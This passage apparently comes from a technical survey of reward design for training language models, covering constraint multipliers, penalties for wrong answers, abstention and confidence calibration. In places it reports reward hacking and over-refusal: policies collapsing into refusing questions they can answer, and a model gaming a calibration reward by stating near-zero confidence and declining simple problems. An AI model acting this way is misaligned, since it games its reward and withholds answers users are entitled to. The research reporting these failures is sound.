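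A gate that never opens gives the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose a response is rewarded only if it meets three independent conditions, and the policy meets each of them 30% of the time. Only 2.7% of responses are rewarded, and about 65% of groups of 16 contain no rewarded response. Summing the three conditions would almost always give some responses in a group higher rewards than others. Liu and colleagues used a milder gate, which keeps a separate reward for correctness when the length reward is unavailable.

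Girgis and colleagues tested a strict gate on a driving benchmark. The benchmark's score multiplies yes-or-no safety checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. Training on this product with GRPO lowered the score on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612, while training with the main safety checks as constraints raised it to 0.774. They attribute the drop to the loss of signal whenever a check fails.

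That explanation is incomplete because a starting score of 0.651 means the model already passed every check in at least 65% of those scenes. Progress rose during training while the collision record got worse, so GRPO may also have magnified small differences in progress between attempts that all passed. PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, also did badly on the product, scoring 0.589.

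*AP-GRPO* (2026), which reconstructs disordered speech, avoids the problem by replacing the product g × R with log g + R. If R is 0.05, raising g from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.01 to g × R but 0.69 to log g + R. The policy can therefore learn to improve g while R is still low.

### Multipliers that overshoot

In the worked example, the third batch was within budget, but λ was still 0.35. If later batches also averaged 1,800 tokens, λ would need seven more updates to reach 0, and until then the penalty would keep pushing the policy to shorten its long responses. The responses may be too short by that point, and once the penalty is gone, they can grow past the budget again.

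Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple game to show how such cycles can grow. One player raises x · y by changing x, and the other lowers it by changing y, so the solution is at (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, each round makes these changes:

new x = x + 0.1y, new y = y − 0.1x.

Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2). Their squared distance from the solution grows by 1% every round, so after 100 rounds they are about 1.6 times as far away as at the start. Here x represents the policy and y the multiplier. A KL penalty makes the real problem more stable, but the standard guarantees still cover only the average over all rounds, not the last model, which is the one developers deploy.

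Li, Ju and Shroff propose "optimistic" updates, in which the policy and the multiplier each respond to a prediction of the other's next value. They prove that the final policy then converges to the best one if training can freely adjust the probability of every response. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy gets close to the best one, with a gap that depends on the network and on estimation errors.

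Simpler changes can help too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method of Moskovitz and colleagues and found that the smooth function used to keep multipliers between −1 and 1 also made them slow to respond. They stayed high for too long after the policy had met its limit, so the paper clipped them at −1 and 1 instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty, applied only to the average cost above the limit. This removes the lag, but the developer once again has to choose the size of the penalty.

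### Limits in the wrong place

A constrained policy tends to end up at its limit when the constrained signal conflicts with the main reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximised a safety score with a floor of −0.6473 on helpfulness, and the trained policy's helpfulness on the training data was −0.6479. In a small grid world, Girgis and colleagues allowed an agent to step on lava in up to 1% of cases, and its violation rate rose towards that limit during training. If a developer sets the limit at 5% when 1% is achievable, training doesn't reward the policy for getting below 5%.

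This makes it important to choose limits in meaningful units. A limit of 2,000 tokens or a 1% violation rate is easy to understand, but reward-model scores have no meaning on their own, so nobody can tell just by looking whether −0.6473 is a sensible floor. Moskovitz and colleagues found that targets only 10% too high or too low gave worse results than the proxy points.

If the policy can't meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising and leaves little weight for anything else. In one of the driving runs, the constraint on staying on the road took nearly all the weight and the main reward's share approached 0, but the policy still missed its 99% target.

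Even a well-chosen limit on average cost can let some very harmful responses through. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. All of these methods still depend on the cost model. If it underrates the harm in some helpful responses, maximising helpfulness within the limit favours those responses, and the real harm grows while the measured cost stays within the limit.

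## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

A calibration reward lets a model answer every question, as long as it accurately states how unsure it is. A developer can also let the model decline to answer, and set the rewards so that declining has a higher expected reward than answering when the model is unsure. Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers work the same way.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose scoring language models like this. For a chosen threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

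p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.

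Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same choices. At t = 0.75, the model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

### The case against scoring by accuracy

Plain accuracy corresponds to t = 0, where a guess never scores worse than an abstention. RLVR has this property during training. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to evaluation. Developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, and most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so development favours models that invent an answer when they don't know one. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

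They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so anyone judging by accuracy would reject the method. When they stated the penalty in each question, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, though at zero they had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain.

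OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models will still need to abstain even with better search and larger sizes, because some questions are unanswerable and accuracy will never reach 100%. A harder problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when the question sets out a scoring rule and still guess in ordinary conversation.

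Stating the penalty may also have little effect on a model that has never trained with one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. These results suggest that the penalty has to be part of training, though they don't refute the argument about what developers select for.

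### From thresholds to a scoring rule

A model that states its confidence c can serve users with different thresholds. Each user accepts the answer if c is at least t and otherwise treats it as an abstention. To train such a model, a developer can average the threshold scores over all users, with a weight w(t) for each threshold. Thresholds above c contribute nothing, because abstaining scores 0. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), which gives lenient users more weight, the averages are

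correct answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This is the correctness reward minus the Brier score, the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

The derivation also shows why stating c = p maximizes expected reward. At any threshold t, the best policy answers when p is above t and abstains when p is below it, and stating c = p makes that choice at every threshold. A policy could get a perfect Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0, a trick known as confidence reward hacking. But this can't increase the combined reward, because a wrong answer doesn't score more than a correct one at any threshold.

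Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that every continuous, positive weight gives a reward with both properties, as long as the integral for a correct answer is finite. The choice of weight still affects how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If all thresholds count equally, a correct answer receives c and a wrong one receives c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier version. This reward penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, so a policy that can't judge its chances exactly does better to underestimate them.

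### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with this averaged reward. They tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The last column gives the Brier score a model would get by stating its average accuracy every time.

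| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Trained on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.218 |

The trained model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did. Its accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with ordinary training, although with 100 problems that gain may be noise.

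A calibration reward may not be necessary to get a confidence estimate. PPO already trains an extra network to predict the reward, and Wu and colleagues tried using that network's prediction at the end of a response as the confidence. This gave a Brier score of 0.141, better than that of the model's stated confidence.

The stated confidence transferred better to SimpleQA, where its Brier score was 0.341, compared with 0.525 for the extra network. The evidence is mixed for Wu and colleagues' claim that calibration is a transferable skill. Training made the model better at ranking its answers on SimpleQA, raising the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. However, the model was still far too confident on a subject it hadn't trained on. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and stating 5.8% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.055.

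They also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, so that a user could see which steps were doubtful. Only the final answer had a known grade, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them hides overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% each give a product of only 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the lowest-confidence rule reached an AUROC of 0.788, against 0.741 for multiplication.

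### Rewards with three fixed levels

A simpler design fixes the threshold and rewards the abstention itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. They used GRPO on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
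|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three levels | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward halved the wrong answers and cost 3.7 points of accuracy.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward r for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + r)/2.

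| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The same reward had very different effects on the two models. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so at a threshold of 0.5 it lost points on average by answering everything. Qwen got 67.5% right and gained points on average by doing so. The test set had only about 100 questions, but these gaps are too large to be noise.

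Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a policy to abstain, because it can't reinforce a response that the policy never produces. Granite abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and 0% after it. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it first on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained 39% of the time but got only 35% of the problems right, compared with 66% for reinforcement learning alone.

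### Collapse into abstention

Early in training, a policy may get most questions wrong. If it is right 30% of the time and the penalty is 9, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average. The quickest way to raise the reward is to abstain on every question, including those the policy could answer or could soon learn to answer. When every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are 0 and the group provides no learning signal. Even if the policy answers 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain only abstentions.

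Mohamadi and colleagues saw large penalties for wrong answers cause both temporary and lasting collapses into abstention. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. A penalty of 1 cut this to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles by step 80, but this fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything.

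A KL penalty may not prevent this, even though it pulls the policy back towards a model that answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Let h be the probability that the policy answers. The reward changes the log odds of answering with a strength proportional to h(1 − h), and the pull of the KL penalty contains the same factor, which is about 250 times smaller at h = 0.001 than at h = 0.5. Both forces therefore become very weak as h approaches 0, and the policy can stay near total abstention for a very long time.

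They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed only the reward updates from the hard questions. Those updates had therefore taught the model to refuse easy questions too. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

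This set-up made collapse likely, because Che and colleagues chose a mixture on which answering everything loses points, and the first token of each response had to be either "answer" or "refuse". Collapse does not always happen when answering everything loses points. At a threshold of 0.5, Granite answered about a fifth of the medical questions and was right on roughly 70% of those.

Che and colleagues propose requiring an answer every time during training, rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use the model. On the same mixture, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and lowered the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not carry over to confidence the model writes out.

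### One threshold for every use

A fixed penalty builds one user's priorities into the policy. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their puzzle models under the other models' penalties. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors were not penalized, but −2.36 when 20 points were deducted for each error. The model trained with a 10-point penalty scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty.

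The choice of evaluation can hide this. Wei and colleagues found that a reward of 0 for abstaining led to a higher score than a reward of 0.5, by 37.2 points to 34.7. But their measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives no credit for abstaining, exactly as the reward of 0 does. If each abstention counts as half a correct answer, the reward of 0.5 leads to the higher score, by 51.6 to 49.2.

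Putting the threshold in the prompt would let one model serve users who want different thresholds. Wu and colleagues tried this before turning to stated confidence. They gave each training question a random threshold, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once.

He, He and colleagues (2026) explain more specifically, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. If two of four responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the advantages are −0.87 and 0.87 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. Only groups that also contain a correct answer preserve any information about the penalty, and such groups were rare. Che and colleagues point out that the division can also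 make training favour answering whenever p is above 0.5, regardless of the intended threshold. This happens when one response in a group of 16 is an answer and the rest are abstentions, because the answer's advantage is then 3.75 if it is right and −3.75 if it is wrong.

He et al. removed the division. Large penalties then dominated the updates, so the team multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This scales all three rewards equally, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

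When they restored the division, the model stopped responding to the threshold, which supports their explanation. But the model also failed to respond to the threshold when they kept b at 1 throughout, so the penalties must also be large enough early in training. The trained model still missed the 90% target on average. On a version of SimpleQA, its average score across thresholds was −0.107, worse than abstaining on every question.

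### Graders that misjudge abstentions and guesses

These rewards work only if the grader treats abstentions as intended. The two-level reward in TruthRL gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, and abstention almost disappeared. More detailed grading doesn't necessarily solve this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the criteria for WildBench, a benchmark that rates responses on a ten-point scale, suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for an answer with minor made-up details.

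Lenient graders also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers. If a grader accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has a 76% chance of being accepted, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining even at a threshold of 0.75.

An overly strict grader can make a policy abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. This is probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining, even when the policy knew the answer.

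## Training the answer and the confidence on separate tokens

When GRPO uses a summed reward, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so the same signal trains both the answer and the stated confidence. The standard example of a summed reward is correctness minus the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used and later papers call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A developer can instead keep correctness and calibration as separate rewards and apply each only to the tokens it concerns.

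### Two blocks, two advantages

Ma and colleagues call their version Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The policy writes its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence c. The reasoning block earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence block earns

−|c − T|, where T = m · (group accuracy) + (1 − m) · a.

Here a is 1 if the response's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mixing weight m, normally 0.5, sets how much of the target T comes from the whole group. Like GDPO, DCPO normalizes each reward with its own group mean and standard deviation, but it does not add the two resulting advantages. Instead, a mask applies the answer advantage to the reasoning block and the confidence advantage to the confidence block.

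Suppose two of four responses are right, so the targets are 0.75 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones. The table uses Ma and colleagues' convention of dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size.

| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, reasoning block | DCPO, confidence block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.43 |
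| Wrong | 0.9 | −1.43 | −1 | −1.71 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.44 | −1 | 0.85 |

The last response gives a wrong answer with sensibly low confidence. RLCR makes both less likely, while DCPO makes the answer less likely and the low confidence more likely.

RLCR's mistake of rewarding confidence tokens for correctness largely evens out over many samples. The answer is already right or wrong by the time the policy writes its confidence, so the correctness reward adds noise but doesn't favour any confidence level on average. However, applying the calibration reward to the answer tokens does change what the policy learns about answering.

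### Do the two goals conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that they do. For a single prompt, they compare the direction of training that raises accuracy fastest with the direction that most reduces a calibration loss, which measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy. They make two assumptions: the policy's average confidence is above its accuracy, and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers. The product of the two directions is then

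−(slope of the loss as confidence rises) × Cov(a, c).

The first assumption makes the slope positive and the second makes the covariance positive, so the product is negative and the directions are more than 90 degrees apart. Training on correctness raises average confidence at a rate of Cov(a, c), by the covariance rule given earlier, and this policy is already too confident.

This is consistent with the proof by Tan and colleagues, described earlier, that maximising a reward like RLCR's leads a policy to answer as well as it can and state its true chance of being right. The proof is about the policy with the highest reward, whereas the conflict is about a single update to an overconfident policy. The policy with the highest reward isn't overconfident, so the first assumption fails there. Even for an overconfident policy, some third direction can improve both goals unless the two directions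 are exactly opposite. Here it is easy to find one, because a policy can lower its confidence without changing any answer. The conflict can still matter, since real training runs stop before they reach the best policy.

But the proof of the conflict is incomplete. Ma and colleagues hold accuracy fixed when they differentiate the calibration loss, although the same update changes it. A policy that is right half the time and states 0.9 on right answers and 0.7 on wrong ones has an average confidence of 0.80, which is 0.30 above its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy to 60% without changing those two values, average confidence rises to 0.82 and the gap shrinks to 0.22. The gap can't grow in this way, because average confidence rises by the increase in accuracy times the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, and that difference is never more than 1. This agrees with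 the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, in which RLVR improved ECE by raising accuracy towards the model's inflated confidence.

The conflict in RLCR comes from low confidence. At a stated confidence of c, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², a difference of 2c. This difference is 1.9 points at c = 0.95, nearly twice what a reward for correctness alone would give, but only 0.2 points at c = 0.1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes up for this if all the responses state the same confidence, but not if their confidence varies. On a hard problem, a wrong answer stated at 0.5 scores 0.24 less than one stated at 0.1, so confidence can affect the update more than correctness does. In DCPO, the reasoning block gets the full point for a right answer whatever the confidence. If this is the main problem with summing the rewards, RLCR should lose accuracy mostly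 on hard questions.

### Results on mathematics and code

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in groups of eight for about 120 steps. They also trained a larger Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics, and Qwen3-8B on code. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks or three coding benchmarks:

| Model and task | GRPO accuracy | RLCR accuracy | DCPO accuracy | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
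|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4–60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.186 | 0.175 |

GRPO has two figures in the first row because its accuracy depended on the prompt. It scored 60.4% with the prompt it was trained on and 57.4% with a prompt that also asked for its confidence. RLCR's accuracy is therefore 3.9 points lower than GRPO's with the first prompt and 0.9 points lower than GRPO's with the second.

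DCPO improves on RLCR mainly in accuracy, and the differences in ECE are small. On MATH-500, the largest and easiest of the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with both methods. DCPO's whole lead comes from four sets of competition problems, as expected from the argument about low confidence, but those sets contain only 145 problems in total. On AIME 2024, the gap between 41.6% and 32.8% is less than three problems out of 30. Ma and colleagues sampled answers to the smaller sets four times, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems or the training run.

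They also tried DCPO without separating the two blocks. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258, which they take as evidence of strong interference in a shared update. But RLCR also uses a shared update, and its ECE was only 0.139, so much of the damage to calibration must come from something specific to this version of DCPO, perhaps how its confidence reward behaves in a sum.

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on Qwen3-8B with the same training problems and benchmarks. They then tested the models on factual questions, which were not part of the training.

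| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 |

DCPO again beat RLCR on accuracy by more than four points, though the two were again nearly equal on MATH-500. This time RLCR was better calibrated, and DCPO was less accurate than GRPO, which scored 63.8% when it did not have to state a confidence. The RLCR model in this comparison wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which may explain both its better calibration and its larger loss of accuracy.

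Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested separation more directly in *Confidence Before Answering* and got the opposite result on accuracy. They had Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence, c, before solving the problem. The confidence reward was the negative squared difference between c and the group's accuracy. They trained on mathematics only, once with separate rewards for the confidence and the solution, and once with both rewards applied to the whole response.

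| Rewards | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, code | ECE, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to the whole response | 52.8% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Separate | 49.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Sharing the rewards gave better accuracy and calibration on mathematics, while separating them gave better calibration elsewhere. The order of the blocks could explain why sharing didn't hurt accuracy. When the confidence comes first, the answer can affect the calibration reward only by slightly changing the group's accuracy, so that reward has little effect on how the model learns to answer.

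### The wrong score for a probability

DCPO's confidence reward is an absolute error, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues prove that training the answer and the confidence separately leads to calibrated confidence, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and their own reward isn't one.

Suppose seven of ten responses to a question are right, and nothing in the responses shows which ones. If half the target T comes from the group's accuracy and half from whether the response itself is right, T is 0.85 for the seven right responses and 0.35 for the three wrong ones.

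| Stated confidence | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.0525 |
| 0.85 | 0.150 | 0.0750 |

When the true probability of success is 0.7, a policy rewarded for low absolute error gets a higher reward by stating 0.85. Absolute error is smallest at the median of the targets, which is 0.85 here because most responses are right. If the probability were 0.3, the best number to state would be 0.15. Squared error is smallest at the mean of the targets, which equals the true probability in both cases.

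The mixed target causes a different error when the policy can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The policy should then state confidences of 1 and 0, but the reward is highest at 0.85 and 0.35, which gives an ECE of 0.21. Changing to squared error doesn't fix this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mixed target preserves the right optimum for each question under a strictly proper rule, but the proof treats all responses to a question alike. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens with squared error when the policy knows more about a particular response. With equal mixing and groups of eight, a policy that gets a question right 70% of the time but is 90% sure of one answer earns the most reward by stating about 0.81.

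These distortions affect only some questions. If the responses in a group are all correct or all incorrect, the group's accuracy equals each response's own outcome, so mixing the two changes nothing. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each training question, 61% of their mixed targets were exactly 0 or 1.

The reason for using group accuracy at all is to reduce noise. At p = 0.7, a single outcome has a variance of 0.21, while the average of eight has a variance of about 0.026. Ma and colleagues compared several values of m:

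| Share of the target from group accuracy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The analysis of the best confidence to state doesn't predict this pattern. Calibration was worst with group accuracy alone, even though the best number to state in that case is the question's true success rate. With a share of 0, the policy does best to state only 0 or 1, yet ECE was nearly as good as at 0.5. One possible reason is that group accuracy rewards recognising easy types of question without checking the answer at hand, which may fail on harder tests. On AIME 2025, ECE was 0.433 with group accuracy alone and 0.141 with each response's own outcome alone.

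DCPO also divides the confidence reward by its standard deviation within the group, which can favour overconfidence for the reason explained earlier.

### Shared weights and repeated numbers

The mask controls which advantage each token receives, but one network produces both blocks. An update that makes a lower confidence more likely changes weights the network also uses to solve problems. In the comparison by Ni and colleagues, the accuracy of both DCPO and RLCR declined during training as their confidence improved.

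Li and colleagues show that a calibration reward can badly degrade answers when it is used without a correctness reward. They trained a model on correctness first and then on the confidence reward alone. In the second stage, responses became much shorter and the model began to refuse simple problems. When asked to find an unknown in a short vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context. This is confidence reward hacking, since a model that never answers can predict its failure perfectly. DCPO trains both blocks at the same time, which keeps a correctness reward in place.

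Whether the rewards are summed or separate, a policy can only learn from the confidences it tries. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, according to Wang and colleagues. Suppose a policy chooses between stating 0.95 and 0.3 when its true chance of being right is 0.3. The gradient towards 0.3 is proportional to the product of the two choices' probabilities, so it is about 25 times smaller when the policy states 0.3 1% of the time than when it does so half the time. The same factor slowed the recovery from total abstention described earlier.

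In one of their RLCR runs, ECE improved during training but AUROC did not, because the policy shifted probability among a few common numbers. Fan and colleagues also found that confidences were concentrated on a few values after both RLCR and DCPO. Each model's confidences were about as varied as if it had used fewer than ten values equally often.

Wang and colleagues therefore add supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They use an equal number of training examples for each confidence level and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in the correct examples. Starting from this model improved calibration and the ranking of answers for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed similar.

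### Keeping one reward

If summing made a loss of accuracy unavoidable, a better-designed sum wouldn't help. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, got close to RLVR's accuracy with a single reward for the whole response. Their policy states two confidences: c in the answer and s in the reasoning behind it. The reward is

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)² − k₁(c − s)²

wrong answer: −c² − k₂s².

This is RLCR's reward with an extra penalty. After a right answer, the penalty grows with the difference between the two confidences, and after a wrong answer it grows with confidence in the reasoning. Lee and Lee tested three models on six mathematics benchmarks:

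| Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLCR ECE | RL-ARC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

RL-ARC lost half a point or less on the two Qwen models, but 2.8 points on the Llama model. RLCR lost only 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B, far less than in the other two comparisons on that model, so the loss from summing rewards evidently depends on the training set-up. Lee and Lee didn't include DCPO, so these results can't show which approach is better.

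Their reward also favours underconfidence. With both weights equal to k, the best confidence in an answer with probability p of being right is

c = p / (1 + k · p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.7 and k = 0.5, that is 0.63, and the confidence in the reasoning is 0.44. Answering wrongly still doesn't increase the policy's expected reward, because the highest expected reward is p²/(1 + k · p(1 − p)), which rises with p.

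Part of the improvement may come from lowering the model's confidence, which can help a model that starts out overconfident. On benchmarks unlike the training data, using only the penalty for wrong answers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while using only the penalty for right answers gave an ECE of 0.21. RL-ARC did less to help that model separate its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC on mathematics of 0.60, against 0.58 for RLCR.

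### Reading confidence from a token's probability

In a multiple-choice task, a developer can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to the token that names its choice, so the model doesn't have to write its confidence as a number. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues show why this fails for a model that reasons first. They sampled 64 responses to each question from three untuned Qwen3 models. In at least 94% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

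They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different choice. The model changed its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. The token therefore mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability shows how clearly the reasoning supports that choice, even when the reasoning is wrong. Rewarding well-calibrated responses wouldn't help much, because the model produces almost none.

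Their solution separates the tokens more completely than DCPO does. They set the GRPO advantage of the decision token to zero and train that token with an ordinary supervised loss. After a right decision, the target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option. After a wrong one, the target is an equal probability for every option, so that the token doesn't start to contradict the reasoning. These are averages over two sets of common-sense questions and two content-moderation tasks:

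| Qwen3 model | GRPO accuracy | Separate loss, accuracy | GRPO ECE | Separate loss, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 81.9% | 82.7% | 0.171 | 0.113 |
| 4B | 87.8% | 87.5% | 0.117 | 0.077 |
| 8B | 88.3% | 88.8% | 0.110 | 0.065 |

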